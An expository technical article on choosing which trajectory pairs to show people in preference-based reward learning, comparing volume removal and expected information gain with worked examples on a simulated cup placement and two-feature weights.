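# Choosing Which Trajectory Comparisons to Show People When Learning a Task Goal

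## How a goal is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from their choices between examples of behaviour. Typically the person watches two short clips of a robot, says which is better, and repeats this tens to thousands of times. The computer uses the answers to learn a numerical score for behaviour, and a training program then searches for behaviour that scores highly.

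The method belongs to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can recognise a good result, but a simple formula over the robot's sensors will often reward something else. An older remedy is to have a person demonstrate the task. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that demonstrations are often poor because robots with many joints are hard to steer by remote control and people have cognitive limits. Choosing between two clips takes no skill at steering. Christiano and colleagues needed 900 such choices, and less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

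Comparing trajectories takes people time, so it matters which pairs they see. Pairs can be picked at random or by one of several rules, including volume removal, information gain, ensemble disagreement, and rules that score a question by its effect on behaviour. These rules all need a form for the reward, a model of how people answer, and a record of what is still uncertain about the reward after the answers so far.

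### Trajectories, rewards and queries

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The state describes the world at one moment, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of a cup, and the action is what the robot does next. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments of one to two seconds, and found that a longer segment taught the learner more in total but less per frame. With very short segments, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

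A reward function gives each trajectory a number, higher for behaviour the person wants more. A query is a pair of trajectories, and the answer (or label) is the person's choice of the better one. The method assumes that the answers are based on some reward function, even though the person could not write it out.

Two forms of reward function are common. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use the linear one:

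R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is a list of d features that the designer chose in advance (such as how smooth the motion is or how close the arm comes to an obstacle), and w is the list of unknown weights, so the learner has only a few numbers to find. A query provides information about w only through the difference in features, ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B), because trajectory A has the higher reward exactly when w · ψ > 0. An error-free answer therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin.

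The other form is a neural network that gives a reward r(s, a) to every single step, with the steps added up over the clip:

R(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

A network does not need hand-chosen features, and it can in principle represent an abrupt change from success to failure if the answers contain evidence of one. However, it has a very large number of parameters, which makes it much harder to track what is still uncertain about the goal.

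### Why comparisons and not scores

An alternative to comparing two clips is to show one and ask for a score from 1 to 5. Scores can be turned into comparisons, but comparisons can't be turned back into scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task they randomly assigned 100 people to either score or compare, then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparison was more accurate and faster on all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The difference in accuracy was large for distances between cities (17% wrong when comparing, 46% when scoring) and areas of circles (6% against 18%). It was negligible for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), which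 have no true answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between people instead.

Even when comparisons are less noisy than scores, they may not give better estimates, because each comparison carries less information. Shah and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate with the number of answers under both methods, so comparisons give the lower error once their noise is low enough. The theorem gives little guidance on how low the noise must be, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. In practice, they recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values and comparing the results.

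None of those seven tasks involved judging movement. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) come closer in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, where 100 people judged how human-like an animated figure's gestures were. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. Those figures describe the average of twelve people, but a reward learner usually gets judgements from one person at a time. For a single judge, Wolfert and Kucherenko give estimates, which they call pessimistic, of 0.23 for pairs and 0.14 for ratings. Pairs are again more reliable, but both values are low.

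In machine translation, ratings can work better than comparisons. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found almost the same agreement between judges for pairs (0.24) and for 5-point ratings (0.23). Agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28 after a correction for each judge's habit of using one part of the scale. A reward model also learned better from the corrected ratings than from the pairs. Judges agreed with their own earlier answers more often when comparing, but the samples were too small for that difference to be significant.

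People use rating scales this way with robot clips too. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectory segments, and some put only one trajectory into certain rating classes. They also often gave different ratings to trajectories that the simulator scored similarly. The paper interprets these differences as real preferences that the simulator's reward misses. That may be right, but inconsistent rating would produce much the same pattern.

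Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, and they know of one that argues the opposite. They propose collecting both. In their simulations with a fixed budget, the mixture beat either kind alone when the ranking of the best items mattered most. For clips of movement, the case for comparisons seems fairly good, but it rests on consistency and speed. Wolfert and Kucherenko point out that a comparison shows which clip is better, not whether either is good. A person who prefers a poor clip to a very poor one gives the same answer as a person who prefers a success to a failure. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the learner therefore has to infer the line between success and failure from answers that don't indicate where it is.

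### The response model

People make mistakes, and they make more of them when the two options are close. A response model turns this into a formula: it states the probability of each answer for any given reward function. Nearly all work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(person prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

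The formula uses only the difference in reward, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies the rewards by a constant β that stands for how reliably the person answers. Setting β = 2 raises the probability for a margin of 1 from 73% to 88%.

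In this model a person almost never errs when the margin is large, which overestimates people's accuracy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random regardless of what the clips show. The probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value plus 0.05, so a margin of 1 gives 71% and no margin gives more than 95%.

Their assumed error rate of 10% is close to one measured in the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where 12.8% of experts' answers to pairwise queries were errors. Counting errors requires a standard of correctness, which in simulated tasks is usually the simulator's own reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a reason to distrust that standard. Its interface displayed each segment's total reward next to the clip, but in pairs of the kind it illustrates, most of the five volunteers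 still preferred the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring motion can look clumsy. Some of what researchers record as human error is probably human judgement about something the simulator leaves out.

### From answers to a belief

The simplest way to use the answers is to find the single reward function that makes them most probable. Christiano and colleagues do this by training a network to minimise the sum of −log P(answer given) over all queries. An answer to which the network assigned a probability of 73% adds 0.31 to this sum, and the opposite answer would have added 1.31.

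A single best fit gives no sign of which other reward functions would fit nearly as well, and most rules for choosing queries depend on exactly that. So the learner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

Suppose two candidates start out equally likely. For one query, the first predicts a margin of +1 in favour of A and the second predicts a margin of −1. The person picks A. That answer had a probability of 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second, so the belief moves from 50:50 to 73:27. A second query with the same predicted margins and the same answer moves it to 88:12, and a third moves it to 95:5. No candidate's probability reaches zero, so later answers can raise it again if early mistakes lowered it.

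The response model determines how much a mistaken answer changes the belief about the goal. Suppose the two candidates predict margins of +5 and −5, and the person presses the wrong key by mistake. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the belief in the wrong candidate rises from 50% to 99.3%. With the 10% allowance for random answers, it rises to 94.4%, so fewer correct answers will undo the mistake.

For a linear reward with a few weights, Biyik and colleagues represent the belief by a set of weight vectors drawn at random in proportion to their probability. They restrict the vectors to length at most 1, because w and any positive multiple of w rank all trajectories identically. (Length still matters in the Bradley-Terry formula, where longer vectors predict more consistent answers, so it has the same effect as β.) For neural networks, such sampling takes a great deal of computation, so researchers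 either train several networks separately and treat them as a rough sample or, like Zhou and Biyik, confine the belief to a small number of directions in the network's parameter space.

### What the learner does not know, and what the person cannot say

Suppose the belief, averaged over all its candidates, gives A and B an equal chance of winning. This can happen in two ways. In the first, every candidate predicts a margin of zero, so the person will choose more or less at random and the answer won't change the belief. In the second, half the candidates give A a 99% chance of winning and the other half give B a 99% chance. The person then has a clear preference that the learner doesn't know, so a single answer nearly settles which half is right.

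Entropy puts numbers on this. It measures unpredictability in bits, and for an answer with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = ½. The entropy of the averaged prediction, the predictive entropy, is 1 bit in both situations. The person's own unpredictability accounts for all of it in the first and for only 0.08 bits in the second, where the remaining 0.92 bits come from the learner's ignorance. Statisticians call the learner's part epistemic uncertainty and the person's part aleatoric. A rule that looks at predictive entropy alone cannot tell the two situations apart, and other rules discount the person's part in different ways. The lecture notes of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put the ideal in one line: the model is uncertain, but the human can give a clear answer.

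This division is only as accurate as the response model. The learner doesn't observe how unsure the person is, but computes it from the assumed formula. If the formula is wrong, the learner will count some of the person's uncertainty as its own, or vice versa.

### One bit per answer, and where the pairs come from

The same entropy formula sets a ceiling on what a query can achieve. An answer with two options has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it cannot remove more than 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward. Counting gives the same result: k answers can form at most 2ᵏ different records, so telling 1,000 equally likely reward functions apart takes at least ten answers, even from a person who never errs. Noise lowers the yield a good deal. In the example with predicted margins of +1 and −1, one answer removes about 0.16 bits. (Some interfaces add an "about equal" button, which raises the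 ceiling a little.)

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Someone who finds A slightly better gives the same answer as someone who finds B disastrous. A demonstration, by contrast, gives information at every time step, which is why Bıyık treats how little each comparison reveals as the main reason for choosing queries carefully.

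The learner can obtain pairs of trajectories in two ways. The first is to generate new trajectories. Biyik and colleagues describe a search over the starting state and both sequences of actions for the most useful pair. The search covers a continuous space and is slow, and participants in an earlier study of this kind complained about the waiting. The second is to choose from a candidate pool, a fixed set of existing pairs. N trajectories yield N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 trajectories and 499,500 for 1,000. A selection rule scores all the pairs, or a sample of them, and picks the one with the highest score.

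The pool of trajectories limits what any selection rule can achieve. If every trajectory fails, or every one succeeds comfortably, no choice of pairs will show where the line between success and failure lies. Christiano and colleagues kept refilling their pool with the latest behaviour of the robot or game-player, and when they stopped, the results were sometimes bizarre. In the video game Pong, a program whose queries all came from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The pool also defines the baseline, since random selection means drawing uniformly from it. A rule may therefore look more impressive against random selection when the pool is full of useless pairs than when most pairs are useful.

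### Measures of success

Three measures recur in the literature. The first applies to linear rewards and uses the fact that only the direction of the weights affects the ranking. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w*:

cosine = (ŵ · w*) / (|ŵ| |w*|)

The cosine similarity between the true and learned weights is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. True weights of (0.6, 0.8) and learned weights of (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, yet they are 16 degrees apart. If feature differences point equally often in every direction, the learned reward puts 9% of pairs in the wrong order.

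The second measure is the share of pairs ordered correctly, which also works for neural rewards. Guessing gives 50%. The result depends heavily on the test pairs. If most of them compare an obvious success with an obvious failure, a reward that is wrong only near the line between success and failure will score very well. This share also doesn't measure the size of the differences in reward, so Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure of whether the learned differences are right. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards 0, 1 and 10, and the learner estimates 0, 1.5 and 2. All three pairs are in the right order. But if the learner can choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, it takes the middle outcome, because it estimates 1.5 for that and an expected 1 for the gamble. The true values are 1 for the middle outcome and 5 for the gamble.

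The true reward lost in that choice, 4, is the regret, the third measure:

regret = true reward of the best available behaviour − true reward of the behaviour that the learned reward ranks best

Regret is closest to what the person cares about. Errors that never affect a decision don't change it, but a single error at the top of the ranking can make it large. It is also the hardest to measure cleanly, because someone has to train a policy (the program that chooses actions) on the learned reward, and the training may fall short. Christiano and colleagues compared the true reward their policies earned with what ordinary training on the true reward achieved. With 700 answers, the two nearly matched on simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better, which taken at face value is negative regret, perhaps because the learned reward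 gave credit earlier for promising behaviour.

### A cup on a tray

One small example is enough to work out every selection rule by hand. A robot places a cup on a tray, and the placement succeeds if the cup ends up at most a distance θ from the tray's centre. The true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The person can see whether a placement succeeds. The learner is not given θ, and its starting belief is uniform between 0 and 16 cm.

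Each query shows a cup at the exact centre and a cup at distance x, and the candidate pool contains every x between 0 and 16 cm. The central cup succeeds whatever θ is, which leaves two cases:

- If θ is smaller than x, only the central cup succeeds, and the person always picks it.
- If θ is at least x, both cups succeed, and the person flips a coin.

This is the Bradley-Terry model in the limit of very large β, where answers are perfectly reliable. The person picks the better trajectory with certainty when the margin is 1, and flips a fair coin when it is 0. That coin flip is the only randomness in the answers, so the learner is uncertain only about θ. The example leaves out that a real person might well prefer the more central of two successful cups.

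The cosine is not a useful measure here, because a linear reward whose only feature is the distance has a single weight. Once that weight has the right sign, the cosine equals 1, even though θ is as unknown as before. The useful measures are how narrowly the answers constrain θ and how often the robot would put a cup at a distance where it fails.

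## Choosing pairs by the volume of reward functions they rule out

When the reward is linear, a query divides the space of weights with a plane through the origin, and the answer favours one side. The learner sets the plane by choosing which pair to show. In volume removal, it looks for a pair whose plane splits its belief about the weights evenly, because either answer then rules out half of that belief. If nearly all of the belief lies on one side, the answer is almost certain in advance and rules out very little.

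### Three cuts through a two-feature belief

Suppose the reward for a robot arm has two features, smoothness and clearance from an obstacle, and the person's true weights are (0.6, 0.8). The learner starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length at most 1, which form a disc. Only a vector's direction matters, so we can describe each one by its angle. The true angle is 53°. For now, we assume the person makes no mistakes.

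1. In the first query, A is smoother than B by one unit and has the same clearance, so ψ = (1, 0). The person picks A, because 0.6 is positive. Directions from −90° to 90° remain.
2. In the second, A has one unit more clearance and the same smoothness, so ψ = (0, 1). The person picks A again, and directions from 0° to 90° remain.
3. In the third, A is one unit smoother but has one unit less clearance, so ψ = (1, −1). The margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the person picks B, and directions from 45° to 90° remain.

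Three answers have reduced the disc to an eighth of its area. The middle of the remaining wedge is at 67.5°, 14° from the true direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The third query helped only because each trajectory was better on one of the two features. If A had been better on both, all the remaining weights would have favoured A and the answer would have removed nothing. If feature differences point equally often in every direction, a random pair now has only a one in four chance of cutting the 45° wedge.

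Real people make mistakes, and they could easily make one on the third query. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of −0.2 means the person picks B only 55% of the time. The learner therefore can't delete the weights on the rejected side, so it updates its belief by Bayes' rule instead. The "volume" an answer removes is the total belief lost when the learner multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of the answer under those weights, before it rescales the rest to sum to 1.

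### From the picture to a procedure

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a method for moving systems, and Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail. The main example is a car that shares a road with another car. Each query fixes a scenario, meaning the starting state and everything the other car does, and shows two ways the first car could drive through it. The response model is Bradley-Terry, and the starting belief is uniform.

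The learner does not know which answer it will get, so it prepares for the less helpful one. It looks for the pair that maximises

min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

where E is the average over the current belief. The first term is the volume removed if the person picks A, and the second is the volume removed if the person picks B. Because the person must pick one or the other, the average of 1 − P(A | w) is simply the predicted probability of B. The whole objective is therefore the predicted probability of the less likely answer, which can never exceed ½.

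Each round of the method then goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a sample of weight vectors from the belief with a Metropolis algorithm, a type of random walk. This works efficiently because the belief is log-concave, which means that it has a single peak and no separate islands.
2. It replaces the averages in the objective with averages over the sample. The result is a smooth function of the starting state and of both cars' actions, so a gradient-based search can adjust all of these together until the score stops rising. Only trajectories that the cars could physically drive are allowed.
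3. The person watches the two trajectories and picks one.
4. The learner multiplies the belief by a simplified version of the response model, min(1, exp(±w · ψ)), with a plus sign if the person picked A and a minus sign otherwise. Weights that agree with the answer keep their full probability, and the others lose more the more strongly they disagree.

In the second step, the learner generates both the scenario and the driving instead of searching a list. Its comparisons can therefore cover situations that rarely occur in recorded traffic, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

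Sadigh tested the method on a simulated driver with five hidden weights, for keeping away from the road's edges, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding the other car. Over 200 queries, Sadigh measured the average cosine between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0. One baseline drew two weight vectors from the belief and showed the best trajectory for each, which is stronger than showing random driving. Another used the volume objective but searched a fixed sample of queries. The full method beat both, with t = 122 against the first and t = 35 against the second (p < 0.0001 for both).

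Those statistics show that the advantage was consistent, but not how large it was. Each test also uses 2,000 paired measurements, which may come from ten runs of 200 queries, measured after every answer. If so, measurements within a run are not independent and the p-values overstate the certainty, although I don't expect differences this consistent to disappear.

When the algorithms could choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produce them, active choice still helped but synthesis no longer beat the fixed sample. A few hundred thousand random pairs can cover a space of five feature differences fairly well, but they cover the much larger space of starting states and action sequences badly.

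Sadigh also ran a small study in which each participant answered ten queries to update a reference belief. Participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones. However, most of them had very similar learned weights, so the study does not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator.

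### What the greedy guarantee promises

Finding the best possible sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general. The method is greedy instead: it picks the best next query and ignores the ones after it. This costs less than one might fear, because volume removal has diminishing returns. A given query removes less volume, on average, the later the learner asks it. Mathematicians call this property adaptive submodularity, and a general theorem about it yields a bound:

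volume removed by l greedy queries ≥ (1 − e^(−l/k)) × volume removed by the best strategy in k queries

In expectation, the greedy rule removes at least 63% as much volume as the best strategy with the same number of queries, even if that strategy plans ahead and adapts to every answer. With three times as many queries, the greedy rule removes at least 95% as much, so 30 greedy queries come close to the best possible ten. In general, guaranteeing a share of 1 − ε takes ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best strategy uses.

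The proof assumes that people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that the learner updates its belief with that model rather than the simplified version. It also ignores errors from sampling the belief and from searching for the pair. Ignoring search errors is more doubtful, since the score has many local peaks and a gradient-based search may stop at a low one. Sadigh acknowledges this and does not strictly claim that the method converges. The guarantee compares the learner with the best strategy, which has to choose from the same feasible trajectories. If none of them is informative, the learner learns little even though the guarantee holds.

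A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about the volume removed, and an answer can remove a lot of volume without teaching the learner anything.

### Two identical trajectories get the top score

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query made of two identical trajectories is a global optimum of the volume objective. They work with the expected volume removed. If p is the predicted probability that the person picks A, the answer A removes a volume of 1 − p and the answer B removes p, so the expected amount is

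p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is at most ½, and it reaches ½ whenever p = ½. (The maximin objective also peaks there, so the two always rank pairs in the same order.) If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate reward function gives each answer a probability of ½, so the average is also ½ and the query gets the top score.

Volume removal is flawed because it counts volume before the belief is rescaled. If the person would answer a query at random under every reward function, either answer multiplies the belief by ½ everywhere, which counts as removing half of it. Rescaling then returns the belief to exactly what it was before. For pairs, volume removal also ranks queries in the same order as predictive entropy, since both depend only on how close p, the predicted probability of an answer, is to ½. Both therefore give high scores to queries that the person would answer at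 random.

The cup example shows how badly this can go. Under the starting belief, θ is smaller than x with probability x/16. The person then picks the central cup for certain, and otherwise flips a coin, so the predicted probability of picking the central cup is

p = x/16 + ½(1 − x/16) = ½ + x/32

and the volume score is 2p(1 − p) = ½ − x²/512.

| Distance x of the outer cup | Chance of picking the central cup | Volume score |
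|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 0.500 |
| 4 cm | 62.5% | 0.469 |
| 8 cm | 75% | 0.375 |
| 12 cm | 87.5% | 0.219 |
| 16 cm | 100% | 0 |

The query at x = 0 scores highest, even though both cups stand at the centre and both surely succeed, so the person's choice is random. The answer changes nothing, so the rule selects x = 0 again in every later round. The query at 8 cm, which divides the possible values of θ in half, scores only 0.375, yet its answers are useful. If the person picks the outer cup, θ must be at least 8 cm. If the person picks the central cup, the probability that θ is below 8 cm rises from ½ to ⅔. Volume removal correctly gives a score of zero at 16 cm, where everyone picks the central cup, but it fails to give low scores to questions with random answers.

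### Why it worked anyway, and where it won't

Despite this result, the rule had done well in experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect search. The rule's objective has many local peaks, and a gradient-based search climbs from some starting pair of trajectories until it reaches one of them. That peak is usually a pair of different trajectories, and often an informative one.

The linear reward probably helped too. Any plane that splits the belief evenly gives p = ½, so good questions can also reach the top score, and identical pairs only tie with them. But the rule doesn't rank the good questions any higher. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that is learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 m/s, and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. This splits the range in half, but the person can hardly see the difference. In their user study, participants reported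 more indistinguishable pairs under volume removal than under information gain.

The problem is worse for pass-or-fail goals. Under a linear reward, two trajectories tie for every candidate only if their features are identical, and a designer can filter out such pairs. Under a pass-or-fail reward, any two clear successes tie, and so do any two clear failures, however different they look. If one trajectory in ten succeeds, 82% of randomly drawn pairs are ties. A pair that ties under every candidate scores exactly 0.5. A comparison between a clear success and a doubtful case scores less, even though it could locate the success boundary, because the person either prefers the clear success or chooses at random, which pushes p above ½. When the learner scores every pair in a fixed pool, it finds the pool's true maximum, so it can't rely on stopping at a local peak to avoid ties.

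Adding an "about equal" button partly fixes this. Bıyık and colleagues found in simulation that it improved volume removal, because identical pairs are no longer a global optimum. With three possible answers the maximum score is 0.67, and an identical pair still scores 0.64 under the response model and setting used in those simulations. A perfectly clear question, where half the belief implies answer A with certainty and the other half implies B, scores 0.5.

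### Choosing several pairs at once

Volume removal is also slow, because the learner has to sample the belief and search for a pair after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured 79 to 189 seconds per query across five simulated tasks. Choosing ten queries at a time from a pool of 500,000 pairs cut this to between 4 and 6 seconds. For a robot that tosses a ball into a basket, computing 100 queries would take about four hours one at a time and under seven minutes in batches. Part of the speedup comes from the ready-made pool, since the slower method synthesised its trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that sampling the belief after every answer would still be slow. Batches also let several people answer in parallel.

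Choosing the ten pairs with the highest scores tends to produce a batch of nearly identical questions. The score changes smoothly with the feature difference ψ, so the pairs closest to the best one score nearly as well. In the two-feature example, after two answers, the top ten pairs would all cut the remaining 90° wedge close to 45°. The first answer would halve the wedge, and the other nine would add almost nothing.

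Bıyık and Sadigh compare three ways of spreading the batch out. All of them start from the 200 highest-scoring pairs:

- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters of similar ψ and takes the most central member of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with pairs on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

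On a simple simulated system with noisy answers, all three learned significantly faster than taking the top ten, and successive elimination did best on average. All the batch methods did better there than random selection but worse than choosing one query at a time. In two of the other tasks, a lunar lander and the ball-tossing robot, choosing one query at a time did worse than expected. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search got stuck at poor local peaks. If so, the local peaks that keep the rule from choosing identical pairs can also make it perform worse.

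Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, replace these recipes with a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. For a batch of two queries with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity S between 0 and 1, its simplest form is

probability of the batch ∝ q₁² q₂² (1 − S²)

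Two queries that each score 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.95 get a value of 0.006. Replacing one of them with a query that scores only 0.4 but has a similarity of 0.2 raises the value to 0.038, so the more varied batch is about six times as probable. For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities. This equals the squared volume spanned by the queries' feature vectors, which is unrelated to the volume of the belief. Two settings control how much weight the scores and the diversity receive. Finding the most probable batch exactly is intractable, so the learner adds one query at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues report that this method beat all four earlier batch methods on four robot tasks, although one comparison was not statistically significant.

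Even in a varied batch, later queries are chosen without the answers to earlier ones. In the two-feature example, nine error-free answers reduce the 90° wedge to 9° if the cuts are evenly spaced, but to less than 0.2° if they are made in sequence and each halves what the last one left. Batching also weakens the guarantee. For batches of b queries, Bıyık and Sadigh prove that taking the top scorers or using successive elimination needs b ln(1/ε) times as many queries to remove 1 − ε of the volume that the best strategy would. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, that is 30 times as many, a deliberately pessimistic figure because the proof assumes that only one query in each batch removes anything. In their study with ten people, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing the ball.

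Choosing a diverse batch does not correct the volume score itself. If 500,000 cup queries were spread evenly between 0 and 16 cm, the 200 with the highest volume scores would all have the outer cup within a tenth of a millimetre of the centre, and no choice of ten from those 200 would reveal θ. A determinantal process over the whole pool would do better, but only because a query at 8 cm differs from one at 0. In their 2024 work on batches, Biyik and colleagues kept the determinantal method but replaced volume removal with information gain, citing volume removal's failure with identical trajectories.

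## Choosing pairs by expected information gain

Information gain avoids the flaw in volume removal by comparing the belief before an answer with the rescaled belief after it. The rule measures the learner's uncertainty about the weights w by its entropy, in bits, and picks the pair with the largest expected fall:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H(w) is the entropy of the current belief. The second term is the average entropy of the updated belief, with each answer weighted by its predicted probability. Volume removal gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories, but the expected information gain of that pair is 0, the lowest possible value.

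### From uncertainty about the weights to uncertainty about the answer

Using the definition directly takes a lot of computation. For a pool of 500,000 pairs with two possible answers each, the learner would have to compute a million updated beliefs and estimate the entropy of each one, and entropies over many dimensions are hard to estimate from samples. Choosing experiments this way dates from the 1950s. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) showed how to avoid most of this computation.

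Their rearrangement takes two steps. The expected fall in entropy equals the average, over weights and answers, of the logarithm of new belief over old belief:

information gain = E[log₂ (new belief in w / old belief in w)]

By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals P(answer | w) / P(answer), where P(answer) is the prediction averaged over the whole belief. Substituting it and separating the logarithm gives

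information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the predictive entropy, the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own unpredictability, averaged over the belief. Both are entropies of a single answer, so the learner can compute them for every pair from its current belief. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because a pair scores well when the candidates each predict an answer confidently but disagree on which answer.

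Bıyık and colleagues applied the rule to trajectories in 2019. With M weight vectors sampled from the belief, the score is

(1/M) Σ_answers Σ_w P(answer | w) · log₂( M · P(answer | w) / Σ_w′ P(answer | w′) )

Both sums over weights run through the same M samples. The cost grows with M and the number of answers in the same way as for volume removal, so the better score takes no more computing. (Sampling isn't the only option. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) approximates the belief by a Gaussian and replaces the first term's average with a closed formula.)

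The second term makes the rule prefer questions that people can answer. Take two equally likely candidates that predict opposite margins of the same size, under the Bradley-Terry model:

| Predicted margins | Volume score | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.840 bits | 0.160 bits |
| +3 and −3 | 0.5 | 0.275 bits | 0.725 bits |

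All three queries split the belief evenly, so volume removal cannot rank them. The information gain of the last query is about a hundred times that of the first.

If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero and the two rules would choose the same pairs. They differ only when some questions are noisier than others. Houlsby and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, which covered classification and three sets of preferences derived from numerical data. Choosing by predictive entropy alone did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. On many of the real datasets, predictive entropy did as well as BALD, which they take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise.

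### The cup in bits

In the cup example, the chance of picking the central cup is ½ + x/32, as before. The person's coin flip between two successes carries 1 bit of uncertainty and happens with probability 1 − x/16, so

information gain = H(½ + x/32) − (1 − x/16)

| Distance x of the outer cup | Learner's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
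| 4 cm | 0.954 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.204 bits |
| 8 cm | 0.811 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.311 bits |
| 12 cm | 0.544 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.294 bits |
| 16 cm | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Two cups that are certain to both succeed now score 0, as does any other pair that ties under every candidate. For a pass-or-fail task, this removes the ties that make up much of a random pool.

The original definition gives the same 0.311 bits at 8 cm, as a weighted average over the person's two possible choices. With probability ¼ the person picks the outer cup, which halves the range of θ and yields 1 bit. With probability ¾ the person picks the central cup, which raises the probability that θ < 8 cm from ½ to ⅔ and yields 0.082 bits.

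The best query, though, is at 9.6 cm rather than 8 cm, with a score of 0.322 bits. Moving the outer cup outwards makes a coin flip less likely, and up to 9.6 cm this adds more information than is lost by splitting the range less evenly.

### Adding an "about equal" answer

Most of the loss at 8 cm comes from forcing a choice between two successes. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", using a response model that builds on work from the 1970s on thresholds of indifference:

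P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the trajectories swapped. δ is the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. At δ = 0, the person never presses the "about equal" button and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. At δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person comparing two trajectories with equal rewards says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. When the rewards differ by 3, the person picks the better trajectory 88% of the time and says "about equal" 10% of the time.

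The cup example assumes perfectly reliable answers, which for the new button means that δ lies between zero and the scaled difference between success and failure. The person then says "about equal" whenever both cups succeed, instead of choosing at random, and picks the central cup whenever the outer one fails. At 8 cm the two answers are equally likely and θ determines which one the person gives, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, more than three times the value under forced choice. Either answer halves the range of θ, and 8 cm becomes the best query.

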